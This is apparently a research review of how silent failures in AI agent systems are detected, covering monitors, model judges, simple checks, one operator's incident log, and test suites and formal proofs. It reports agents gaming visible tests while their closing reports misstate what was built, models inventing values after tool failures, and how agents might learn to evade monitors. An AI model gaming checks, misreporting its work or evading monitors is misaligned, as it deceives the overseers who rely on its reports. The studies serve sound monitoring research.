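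When failures are rare, most alarms from even the best signal are false. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if the threshold is set to flag 10% of healthy runs, a quarter of alarms are real when 5% of runs fail, and only 6% when 1% fail. They recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should read first.

An earlier study, *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), reported more optimistic results, with accuracies of up to 98% for a method that learned from labeled failures and 96% for one that learned mostly from normal runs. These accuracies are hard to compare with detection rates. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports that a monitor trained on how past runs ended ranked failing runs better than a language model used as a judge, but the monitor's performance on new tasks and new agents has not been measured.

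### Moving the monitor to another agent

Dubey's monitor failed most clearly on new agents. Dubey calibrated it on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and kinds of failure. Its ranking score was 0.53, about chance, and it flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the score to 0.89. The failures were therefore detectable, but the original calibration reflected what was normal for Qwen.

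A smaller change can also cause false alarms. When Dubey made the agents' choices more random, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs, even after calibration on runs with the same setting.

Other researchers found the same problem. *CURA* (2026) presents a monitor for agents that operate a computer. On runs by a stronger model, the monitor still ranked failures fairly well (0.72), but its false alarm rate tripled. In one experiment in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own programs, a general monitor raised an alarm on 68% of the days when nothing had changed, although it was supposed to do so on at most 5%.

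Recalibration takes little computing. Dubey's monitor needs 1.7 seconds to learn from healthy runs, and about 15 such runs are enough to start. But someone has to establish that those runs were healthy, which is the problem the monitor was meant to solve. They also have to notice when recalibration is due, for example after an unannounced model update.

Automatic recalibration doesn't solve this. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyzes monitors that keep adjusting their own threshold to hold the false alarm rate steady. This works, but the threshold also adjusts to slow decline, so an agent that gets slightly worse every week might never trigger an alarm.

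Sometimes a monitor has no healthy period from which to learn what normal behavior looks like. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models' reasoning declined from the first turn of a long conversation. In one of its tests, the best monitor detected 6.7% of the changes at a 5% false alarm rate, which is hardly better than chance.

### Simple checks on the finished run

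Dubey also tried checks that need no calibration. The simplest has five lines of code and tests whether the run ended with an answer. It raises an alarm if the last step is empty or contains only a tool call.

To test it, Dubey collected 30 runs without planting any failures, and 11 failed anyway. In seven of these, the agent stopped without answering or reporting an error. The check caught all seven and flagged no other runs. Three more runs contained invented counts, and the trained monitor caught one of them. Overall, the monitor ranked these natural failures no better than chance. The sample is very small, but this result is a reason to be wary of relying on results from planted failures.

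A second check recalculates the answer. Suppose an agent has to report the total price of three items, and the tool returns $120, $85 and $40. If the agent reports $235, a script that adds up the tool's results gets $245 and raises an alarm. If the agent never looks up the third item and reports $205, the total matches the results it received, so the run passes. A third check catches this by comparing the agent's calls with a list of the calls the task requires.

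Dubey compared these checks with the monitor on the same 120 runs, of which 57 had failed:

| | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

This test favored the checks, because Dubey had written them after looking at failures in these runs. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, recalculating the total caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%. They flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, again without adjustment, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs. The first two tests included 127 healthy runs and produced no false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 2.4%.

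If 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the rates from the first test hold, the monitor would raise 27 real alarms and about 166 false ones. The two checks together would raise 48 real alarms and few or no false ones.

The checks do so well because each task has a total that a script can calculate and a known list of required calls. A request such as "summarize what customers complained about" has no total to check, and the required calls may depend on what the agent finds. Dubey also compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return, a check similar to the invariants in SilentGuard but simpler. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases of corrupted context.

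*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports much weaker results for a cheap monitor. The monitor takes about 7 microseconds per run and withholds the answer after two tool errors, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld answers in 33.5% of the tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced that share to 37.1%. When Gurram rescored the runs with a stricter method, the monitor did worse than chance. Of the 186 answers it withheld, 100 were wrong, while random selection would have caught about 130 wrong answers.

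The rule about numbers did especially badly. Only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with more than half of all answers. One reason is that it treated list numbers and parts of dates as invented figures. Dubey's version checks only amounts of money and accepts sums and differences of the tool's figures. It flagged none of 25 healthy runs. In a separate test where Dubey provoked agents into inventing inputs, it caught about half of the cases.

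Gurram's comparison with random selection is a useful test for any monitor. Dubey's monitor flagged 42 of the 120 runs (35%) and caught 31 of the 57 failures (54%). Flagging 42 runs at random would catch about 20 failures, so the monitor does better than chance, but by much less than the 54% alone suggests.

None of these checks catches a tool call with a valid but wrong argument. Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first call, for example changing London to Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, but the rule about tool errors hardly responded because the tool worked normally. A recalculated total would also match, since the script would add up the Manchester figures. Comparing the city in the call with the city in the request would catch this error.

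### A second model as judge

Many operators ask another language model whether a run succeeded. This needs no task-specific setup, but it is slow. Judging every step of a 40-step run would take about 160 seconds at Advani's figure of about four seconds per judgment. Dubey's monitor would need about 35 milliseconds, including the time to collect telemetry.

Dubey planned to save time by calling a judge only when the monitor found something suspicious. Dubey assumed the judge would detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases, but in a test on 161 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. In simulations with the assumed rates, the monitor and judge together detected 82% as many failures as judging every step. With the measured rates, this fell to 43%, although they still needed only 6% as many judge calls.

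The judge and the monitor missed different failures. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the corrupted-context cases. The monitor caught all of the corrupted-context cases in the same runs, although it did badly with corrupted content elsewhere.

Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the customer-service runs described at the start. No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65 at ranking silent failures above successes. When allowed to flag 10% of runs, the best judge found 13% of the silent failures. Random flagging would find 10%, and Advani's small word-based classifier found 72%.

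The judges rated runs with confident language such as "successfully" as more complete, whether or not the agent had done the work. Removing the agent's closing message helped the best judge only a little, and giving that judge the full task description didn't help further. In another set of runs, the coding agents didn't write closing messages, and the judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success.

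However, the information given to the judge can make a large difference. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because the text was identical. When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole run and told it to check each step, it flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 correct runs.

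The faults in Mohammadi's study were probably easier to find than those in Advani's, because each was a single wrong step in an otherwise correct run. Advani also told judges to go through the run step by step, which barely helped. Newer models may do better, judging by the GPT-6 Astra detector that Yang and colleagues built for coding agents' reports.

Anyone who uses a judge can make the same comparison with a few correct runs and faulty copies of them. If the judge flags 60% of the faulty copies and 55% of the originals, it barely distinguishes faulty runs from correct ones.

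### Repairing a flagged run

An alarm before the answer reaches the user leaves time to try again. Dubey took the 55 failed runs that the recalculated totals and required calls had flagged, returned each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue from there. The agent received different instructions in different trials:

| Instruction | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| None, just another attempt | 16% |
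| Use the calculator | 28% |
| Check the work again | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, with the values it found | 36% |
| The name of the failed check only | 45% |

Telling the agent which check had failed worked best. It was the only instruction whose improvement over a plain retry remained statistically significant after Dubey corrected for testing several instructions. Giving the agent more information didn't help, even though that information often included the correct total.

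With this instruction, the success rate across all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt, since a plain retry of the same 55 runs would have raised the rate to about 60%. The checks hadn't flagged any correct runs, so none got worse. The trained monitor would have triggered retries of 11 correct runs, and some might then have failed.

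Retries work less well for the failures that the monitor detects best. In a test with 25 live runs, retries fixed only goal drift, in four of five cases. A loop or a series of tool errors often has a cause outside the agent, so a second attempt runs into the same broken tool. For these failures, the benefit of detection is stopping the run early. Dubey's system ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

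Operators should keep a record of every alarm and retry. Naagarajan and Streif warn that someone could use a cheap monitor to drop failing runs quietly, hiding the failures from people who need to know about them. *CURA* also warns that its detection rates come from agents that weren't trying to avoid alarms, and that an agent trained against its monitor could learn to fail in ways the monitor doesn't detect, for example by keeping its runs short.

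## Eight weeks of silent failures in one running agent system

Wu collected real failures, whereas researchers had planted most of those in the previous section. The failures came from a personal assistant that had been running on a single Mac since March 2026. The assistant uses OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects agents to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. About 40 scheduled jobs gather information, search roughly 1,100 notes and send Wu summaries written by language models.

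The system was well tested for a personal project. It had 4,286 unit tests, which each test a small piece of code, and 827 other automatic checks that ran every day. Some of these checks need very little computation. Wu has published the program that runs them as *openclaw-ontology-engine* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and its page there lists one type of check that only looks for a given text in a file.

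Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu recorded 22 failures during which every automatic indicator stayed green. Wu says they stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a 9-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed.

Wu worked with Claude, which helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. Anyone can verify the counts and dates in the public code. The judgments about what caused the failures and which checks would have helped come from the same collaboration that produced the checks.

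### Five classes of silent failure

Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice, not by which job it was in, because the same mechanisms kept appearing in unrelated jobs. The last column is a judgment about the simplest check that would probably have raised an alarm:

| Class | Incidents | Example | Simple check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool stopped at an invalid character, and the monitoring script was down for 7 days | The monitor updated a file today |
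| Wrong assumptions in the code | 4 | A program expected a fixed number of lines per item, but the model sometimes left one out, so a separator line appeared as a title | No title is a separator line |
| Errors that a program hides or shortens | 5 | A digest failed two days in a row, and the alert left out the cause, a used-up quota | The digest exists (this doesn't reveal the cause) |
| Errors that become a false report | 4 | Error messages turned into an industry analysis | No saved finding contains an error message |
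| Missing operational steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler | The job produced output today |

Nobody outside the project classified the incidents, so it isn't known how often an independent reader would agree. Wu thinks reasonable people might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents count as silent failures.

Bugs in ordinary code were usually noticed quickly. The failures that went unnoticed longest came from mismatches between components, such as the list of jobs and the scheduler. Each can look correct by itself, and no test compared the two. Wu's system now compares them every day. At first it also corrected the scheduler automatically, but a bug in that step added the same duplicate entry three times. The check now only reports differences for that reason.

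In the 13-hour case, the agent's own work caused the failure. After finishing a task, it wrote "task complete" in OpenClaw's reserved file `HEARTBEAT.md`. If that file contains any text, the model has to answer with a fixed code whenever nothing needs attention, and OpenClaw removes that code from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, every message to the assistant got an empty reply. A change check on the agent's files would have counted the harmful edit as a sign of work. Counting incoming messages and non-empty replies would have revealed the failure within minutes.

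### How one character became a "platform crisis"

A nightly job called "dream" looks for themes across about 290 notes. It sends the notes to a model in portions, saves the findings in a cache, and then has a model combine them into one text. One night this went wrong:

1. Text copied from the web contained a *surrogate*, half of a two-part code for a character such as an emoji. A surrogate is invalid on its own.
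2. The job reached the surrogate while writing its request to the model and stopped partway. The server rejected the incomplete request with error 400, the code for a malformed request.
3. The job's logging function printed the error to the same output channel that carried the model's findings.
4. The calling program saved everything from that channel, so the cache filled with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
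5. The model that combined the findings treated these lines as material. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", an invented crisis at the company that hosts many AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

Most cheap checks would have passed. The results below follow from Wu's description, since Wu didn't test these particular checks:

| Check | Likely result |
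|---|---|
| The job produced a digest | Pass |
| The cache isn't empty | Pass |
| The cache differs from yesterday's | Pass |
| The digest differs from yesterday's | Pass |
| No line in the cache begins with "HTTP Error" | Alarm |
| The number of saved findings equals the number of successful model replies | Alarm |

A change check catches a run that does nothing because the old output stays in place. But a language model writes new text from almost any input, including error messages, so its output differs from yesterday's whether or not the job worked. Wu calls such failures *fail-plausible*. As in gray failure, the monitoring shows nothing wrong, but the user also receives a false report.

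The two checks that would have raised an alarm both examine the cache, where the error is still easy to recognize. After the model rewrites the error, spotting it requires knowing what happened at Hugging Face. Searching for "HTTP Error" could raise a false alarm if a finding quotes a server error, but comparing the two counts avoids this.

Wu made several changes, including one that removes surrogates, but considers the smallest decisive. It adds `>&2` to the logging command, which sends diagnostic messages to a separate channel so they can't enter the cache.

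The other three incidents in this class had different causes. In one, a monitoring alert entered the chat history as if it were an ordinary reply. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model claimed to be following up on the alert and gave instructions for changing the Mac's disk permissions. In another, a digest that included a list of research papers falsely reported that Wu's software had been publicly released.

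In the last one, the false output came from a fallback script, not a model. When the model call for a weekly review failed, the script sent leftover headings as if they were the review. It recorded `"llm": true` on every run, so checking that field would not have caught the failure. The output passed casual reading for weeks, although Wu's summary table says failures in this class stayed silent for hours to days.

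### Marked and unmarked errors

Experiments suggest that models handle an error much better when something marks it as an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions that only a tool could answer, such as what an account's balance was. The tool never returned a usable value, and in 14.1% of cases the model gave a value anyway or blamed a restriction that didn't exist.

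This never happened in the 172 cases in which the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok", it happened 45% of the time if the value was replaced with "[REDACTED]" and 23% of the time if the value was garbled. The error messages in Wu's cache were more like the "ok" cases, because they reached the model as ordinary findings.

Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 97 to 6. The check is easy to run because a simple script can search for "FAILED", but it relies on the model to recognize the failure.

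A model can't report a problem it hasn't detected. In 2,100 runs with faulty tools, Kaynar and colleagues found that agents gave confident wrong answers in 38% of the runs where a tool was set to return incomplete data, but in only 15% of those where it denied access. An instruction never to invent values reduced the rate for denied access to 6%, but the rate for incomplete data stayed about the same, at 40%.

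The two studies' findings on incomplete data seem to conflict, since shortened responses caused few dishonest answers (3.5%) in Sethi and colleagues' test. This is probably because their responses broke off before the requested value, which made the gap obvious, while a table with half its rows missing still looks complete.

### Who noticed

Wu estimates that a person found about 70% of the failures by reading what the system had sent. The clues were often simple, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that hadn't arrived. Other failures appeared when code that worked on the development machine ran on the Mac, or when one automatic check exposed a fault in another.

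The 70% applies only to failures that the tests missed, because Wu left out everything the tests caught in time. If the tests had stopped 200 other faults during the same weeks, human readers would have found about 15 of 222, or 7%. Wu also notes that an unusually attentive operator may have raised the share. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are also missing from the data, and a reader is especially likely to miss those that never show up in a message.

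Larger companies have had similar experiences. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. OpenAI's tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said it "felt" slightly off. Users' complaints led Anthropic to the Claude Code bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning.

Some programmers seem to distrust passing results in general. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) summarizes a study of 142,387 automatic build and test jobs in 81 industrial projects, in which 11% of the successful jobs were rerun. A rerun suggests somebody doubted the result, but it doesn't prove the job had failed.

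Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, without writing any code. Reading a sample works best for failures that recur. If 5% of digests are wrong and a person reads ten a week, the chance of seeing at least one wrong digest is about 40% in the first week (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 87% after four. This assumes the reader recognizes a wrong digest, which is less likely when the text is as plausible as the "platform crisis".

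Wu also added a daily job in which a model criticizes the previous day's output. The model found real problems, including an invented claim and two bugs in the job itself. It also wrongly reported that a text had been cut off, because the job had given it only a sample of that text. Wu doesn't report a detection rate. The judges that Advani tested performed poorly, which is a reason not to rely on such a job alone.

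### What the existing checks would have prevented

Partway through the study, Wu went back over the first 15 incidents and assessed how the checks would have dealt with each one:

| Assessment | Incidents (of 15) |
|---|---|
| The checks in place beforehand would have prevented it | 0 |
| They would have given a partial warning | 2 |
| The checks added afterwards would block a recurrence | 13 |
| The checks missed it because nobody had considered that kind of problem | 12 |

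The zero largely follows from how the study selected incidents. It included an incident only if the automatic indicators had stayed green, which left out any failure that a check caught. So the zero doesn't measure what share of all failures the 827 checks prevent. The last row is more informative, because it suggests that running the same checks more often would not have helped much.

The figure of 13 is also a judgment, not a count of failures the new checks have stopped. Wu counted an incident if the new checks scored at least half on blocking it, so the checks may only partly cover some of the 13.

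Wu fixed a script that used a piece of code without importing it. Two days later, an automatic editing tool made the same mistake in eight other scripts. Wu then wrote a scanner that checks the whole project for this mistake. By the end of the study, Wu had 14 such scanners and knew of no recurrence of any problem they covered. But the study lasted only eight weeks, and some of the scanners had existed for only part of that time.

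### Checks that tested nothing

Sixty-seven of Wu's checks, about 8% of the final 827, had never worked, yet they passed every day for months. Each check was an entry in a settings file, and the program that ran the checks read their code from one particular field. In these 67 entries, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty piece of code instead, which finishes without an error.

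In a separate bug, the daily summary counted only checks with the status "fail". A check that crashed had the status "error", so the summary ignored it and reported that all the invariants held.

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes the same mistake in a company's release process. A database wasn't ready, so one group of tests ran neither of its two checks and another ran only six of eight. The process looked for violations only among the checks that had run, found none, and approved releases for about two weeks. The recorded run took only 48 seconds, which made it look efficient.

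Jeon's remedy is a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a failure does. The program works out how many checks should run and compares this with the number that did:

| Checks expected | Checks run | Violations found | Old verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine |
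| 2 | 0 | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine |

The new rule blocked the next release for the same six-of-eight result that had previously passed. However, counting the checks wouldn't have caught Wu's 67 checks, because the program ran each of them even though they had no code. To catch those, the program also has to reject empty checks.

This problem is old. *RTj* (2019) is about *rotten green tests*, which are software tests that pass even though the comparisons in them never run. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) quotes a report from IBM that about 20% of formulas were trivially true when engineers first tried to verify a hardware design, and that these formulas always pointed to a real problem.

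Diagnostic tools can mislead in the same way. In Wu's 60-day case, backups to an external drive kept failing, and Wu ruled out six explanations over several weeks before the operating system's log showed that macOS was denying scheduled programs access to the drive. macOS had also blocked Wu's diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the agent system recorded as normal. Wu's tools now save error messages separately and label denied requests as denied.

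Agents make this mistake too. In a case from *Failure as a Process* (2026), a coding agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty output as success. It built a website in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23. Printing the current folder after the command would have revealed the failure immediately.

### Breaking the system on purpose

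Wu discovered the 67 empty checks while testing a new one. Wu had deliberately broken the rule that the new check was supposed to enforce, but no alarm came. Wu now does this for every new check. The test takes four steps, ideally on a copy of the system:

1. Run the check on a healthy system and confirm that it passes.
2. Introduce one fault that the check should catch, and confirm that it raises an alarm.
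3. Undo the fault and confirm that the check passes again.
4. Run the check with its input missing, and confirm that it doesn't pass.

The last step comes from Jeon's case. For the "platform crisis", an operator could add one line of error text to a copy of the cache and see whether the check detects it.

Hill's experience shows why the first step matters. Hill has a program that verifies evidence files and can reject them at 112 points in its code. Hill deleted these rejections one at a time, and in 75 cases every test still passed. After fixing four known faults, Hill repeated the experiment on the rejections, which now numbered 119, and the tests appeared to catch every deletion. But some tests had been failing before any deletion, and the measuring program counted every failed test as a catch. The tests had actually caught 39 of the 119 deletions.

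The tests covered 37 of the original 112 rejections both before and after the fixes, so the fixes had done nothing for the rest of the program. This is a little like Wu's finding that each new check mostly protects against the incident that prompted it. Writing a test for each uncovered rejection raised the score to 112 of 119.

A check that catches one planted fault may still miss similar ones. In *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), the checks on a business agent caught all seven planted faults. Each fault broke exactly one of the rules the checks were written to enforce, so the result shows that the checks work but not how many other faults they would catch.

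Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, tested eleven checks on a program that displays an agent's chat messages. The checks passed on a correct version and raised alarms on a version full of faults, which is the usual evidence that checks work. But when Xu and Tao removed only the code that ignores repeated events, all eleven checks still passed, because a second safeguard, which rejects events with old sequence numbers, hid the omission in every test.

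Xu and Tao added a twelfth check for this fault and then stopped changing the checks. A reader who hadn't seen the test inputs proposed ten new faults, and the checks caught five. The other five escaped because no test supplied the right input:

| Missed fault | Input that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The program ignores repeated events only if they are messages | A repeated status update |
| It remembers only the last event | The same event again, after a different one |
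| It ignores capital letters in session names | Two names that differ only in capitals |
| An update with the same version number reopens a finished task | An update with an equal version number |
| A late confirmation overwrites a more detailed status | A confirmation that arrives after the reply |

In three of the five cases, the faulty program behaved exactly like the correct one on every test input, so no comparison of the results could have caught the fault. Xu and Tao added the five inputs, kept the same comparisons, and caught all five faults. They don't present this as a new detection rate, because they chose the inputs after seeing which faults had escaped. The original rate of five out of ten isn't typical either, because the reader was trying to get past the checks.

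An operator who tests a check by planting only obvious faults will overestimate how well it works. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) reports that the official test in a benchmark of programs for graphics chips caught 83% of 7,384 planted faults. The test missed 9% of simple faults, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign, but 79% of those that made the arithmetic less precise. It allows small differences from the expected numbers, and most of the precision faults stayed within that limit.

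Wu recreated ten past incidents, which are a good source of realistic faults, and added six faults where the checks seemed weak. All 16 set off an alarm, but only after Wu wrote new checks for the weak places.

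## Full verification: test suites, machine-checked proofs and their cost

An operator who finds change-detection checks too weak can fully verify some or all runs. For code, this usually means running a test suite, a collection of automatic tests. A good suite catches far more than a change-detection check, but passing it shows only that the code gave the right results on the inputs somebody thought to test.

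### Repairs that passed the tests and left the hole open

Ordinary tests often miss security problems, because a vulnerability usually has no effect until an attacker supplies an unusual input. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running the model GPT-4o-mini. Some tasks asked for a secure version of unsafe Python code, and others for a repair of a real vulnerability in an open-source project. The 1,030 usable runs then went through four levels of checking:

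1. The code has no syntax errors.
2. It loads correctly and passes the available tests.
3. Bandit, a free tool that searches Python code for known security problems, finds nothing serious.
4. A scoring program finds no likely route for an attack, such as text from a user reaching a function that executes it.

In 252 runs, the code passed the first two levels and failed at least one of the others. Bai and colleagues reviewed all of these runs by hand and confirmed 170 as silent failures. A second reviewer independently judged 35 of the cases and agreed with the first on 28.

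In one task, a program built an operating system command from text a user had typed, so an attacker could add a second command and the computer would run it too. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

The 170 failures fall into three groups:

| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
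| The agent left out a necessary protection | 48.2% | It kept a dangerous function call |
| The agent created a new vulnerability | 30.6% | It wrote a secret key into the code |
| The agent added a protection that doesn't fully work | 21.2% | It compared file paths as plain text, which an attacker can get around |

Bai and colleagues doubt that better test coverage alone would solve the problem. Still, one test with a malicious input would have caught the dangerous command, so it matters whether anyone writes tests from an attacker's point of view.

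Lightweight checks can help here too, if they look for the right sign. The most common failure, with 42 cases, was a dangerous call that the agent had left in place, and a script can search for the names of such calls. Two thirds of the alarms from the study's automatic tools (170 of 252) were real. Some false alarms concerned test code that would never go live. The number of vulnerabilities the tools missed is unknown, because nobody reviewed the patches that passed all four levels.

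The rate of 170 out of 1,030 (16.5%) doesn't measure how often agents leave such weaknesses in ordinary work, because Bai and colleagues chose the tasks to cover many kinds of failure and GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models. Running a second framework and comparing the results would not have been a good safeguard. In 107 of the 170 cases, at least three frameworks left the same weakness in the same task, perhaps because they all used the same model. Several frameworks also included a reviewer agent, but it rarely flagged the problem.

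### When the agent can run the tests

A test suite can become less informative if the agent runs it while working. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a React data table in Angular. React and Angular are both toolkits for building web interfaces. The task called for a reusable library that other programmers could import into their own applications.

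A suite of 222 browser tests compared the new table's behavior with the original's. The tests needed a demo page that displayed the table so they could click on it. GitHub's agent Copilot CLI did the task 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In 12 of the runs, the agent could run the tests and see the names of failed tests, but it could not read the tests' code.

| | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs in which part of the library was missing or unused |
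|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Access, but the agent never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |
| The agent ran the tests | 11 | 221–222 | 7 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries with gaps, and the scores reflected the gaps. In seven of the runs with nearly perfect scores, the agent had written features such as sorting and selection directly into the demo page, while the library's own versions were missing or did nothing. One of these runs produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although the agent's closing report listed the table's components as implemented. The runs that failed 50 tests would have been more useful to someone who needed the library.

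Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing library functions with versions that did nothing and running the tests again. Two of the runs had passed all 29 tests for resizing columns. With the library's resizing code disabled, one still passed all 29, so the tests in that run had never executed that code. The other failed 12. Hill used deletions to test the evidence verifier in much the same way.

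Telling the agent to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal" didn't reliably help. With this instruction, both GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests still had the problem, while none of the three Claude runs did. With looser instructions, all three GPT-5.5 runs and two of the three Claude runs had it. The experiment included only a few runs of a single task, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

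In *The Check Becomes the Spec*, the developer Crosley describes three practices drawn from the experiment, which are keeping some tests hidden until the agent has finished, confirming that each check can fail, and trying the result as an outside user would. Hidden tests that used the same demo page probably would not have caught the missing libraries, since the features worked there, but importing the library into a new, empty application would have. Hidden tests are more useful for behavior that the visible tests leave out.

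Tests that agents write themselves are even weaker evidence. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 real Python projects. After each request, they checked the result with tests hidden from the agent. Agents tended to submit their work once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. On average, 51% of the series ended with all the hidden tests passing, although the same agents completed about 95% of requests given one at a time.

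### Proofs that cover every input

A test tries one input at a time, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. For example, a tester can calculate *n*² + *n* for a thousand whole numbers and get an even result each time, but the next number could still be an exception. A proof rules that out by showing that *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1), the product of two consecutive whole numbers, one of which is always even.

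Programmers can prove statements about software in the same way, but the proofs are extremely long. They therefore write them in the language of a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the part of the system that controls all other programs). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code.

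Language models have made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a software verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or feeding it huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

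A Russian report on the project, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes the method:

1. Take an existing fuzzing test, a small program that passes its input to the library, and compile it for RISC-V, a type of processor.
2. Automatically turn the test into a precise statement that the program doesn't fail on any input up to the size limit.
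3. Have Claude write a proof of that statement for the proof assistant Rocq.

A typical program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. If a bug makes the statement being proved false, no valid proof exists until somebody fixes the bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made the library write past the end of its allotted memory, which attackers can often exploit.

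The proofs cover 239 test programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a programmer's check that a condition holds at that point in the code). This result holds within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and only for programs that do one thing at a time.

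The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer trying a million inputs a second would test about 30 trillion in a year, a 14-digit number. Within its limits, the proof is therefore much stronger evidence than any amount of fuzzing.

Comparing the project directly with seL4's 20 person-years would be misleading, however. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, while the proofs for the 239 programs show only that they don't fail in certain ways.

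The choice of RISC-V also limits how widely the results apply, since most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) begins to close this gap with a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library built into it. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. Like Anthropic's proof, it covers the compiled program, so a compiler bug would not invalidate it.

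### What a proof leaves open

A library whose functions all returned without doing anything would meet the no-crash property on every input. The property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a working library, even though the proof establishes it with near certainty. Checking that a coding agent changed at least one file has a similar limitation.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about the bugs that such a property doesn't cover. A *logic bug* makes software break the unstated rules for how it should work, and it rarely causes the kind of failure that automatic tools detect. For example, a shop's software may charge the wrong customer but otherwise run normally.

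A stronger property rules out more wrong programs. Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers:

| Proven property | Wrong program that has it |
|---|---|
| It never crashes | Returns the list unchanged |
| The result is in ascending order | Returns an empty list |
| The result is in ascending order and as long as the original | Returns a row of zeros |
| The result is in ascending order and contains exactly the original numbers | None |

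Even a valid proof of the last property would not make the result correct for someone who wanted the largest number first.

For some software, a precise description of correct behavior already exists. Anthropic's project also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, conforms to the published standard for its compression format. But no standard defines what makes a dashboard clearer or an answer to a customer polite. Li and colleagues had to write the expected final state of every ThinkingBox task themselves.

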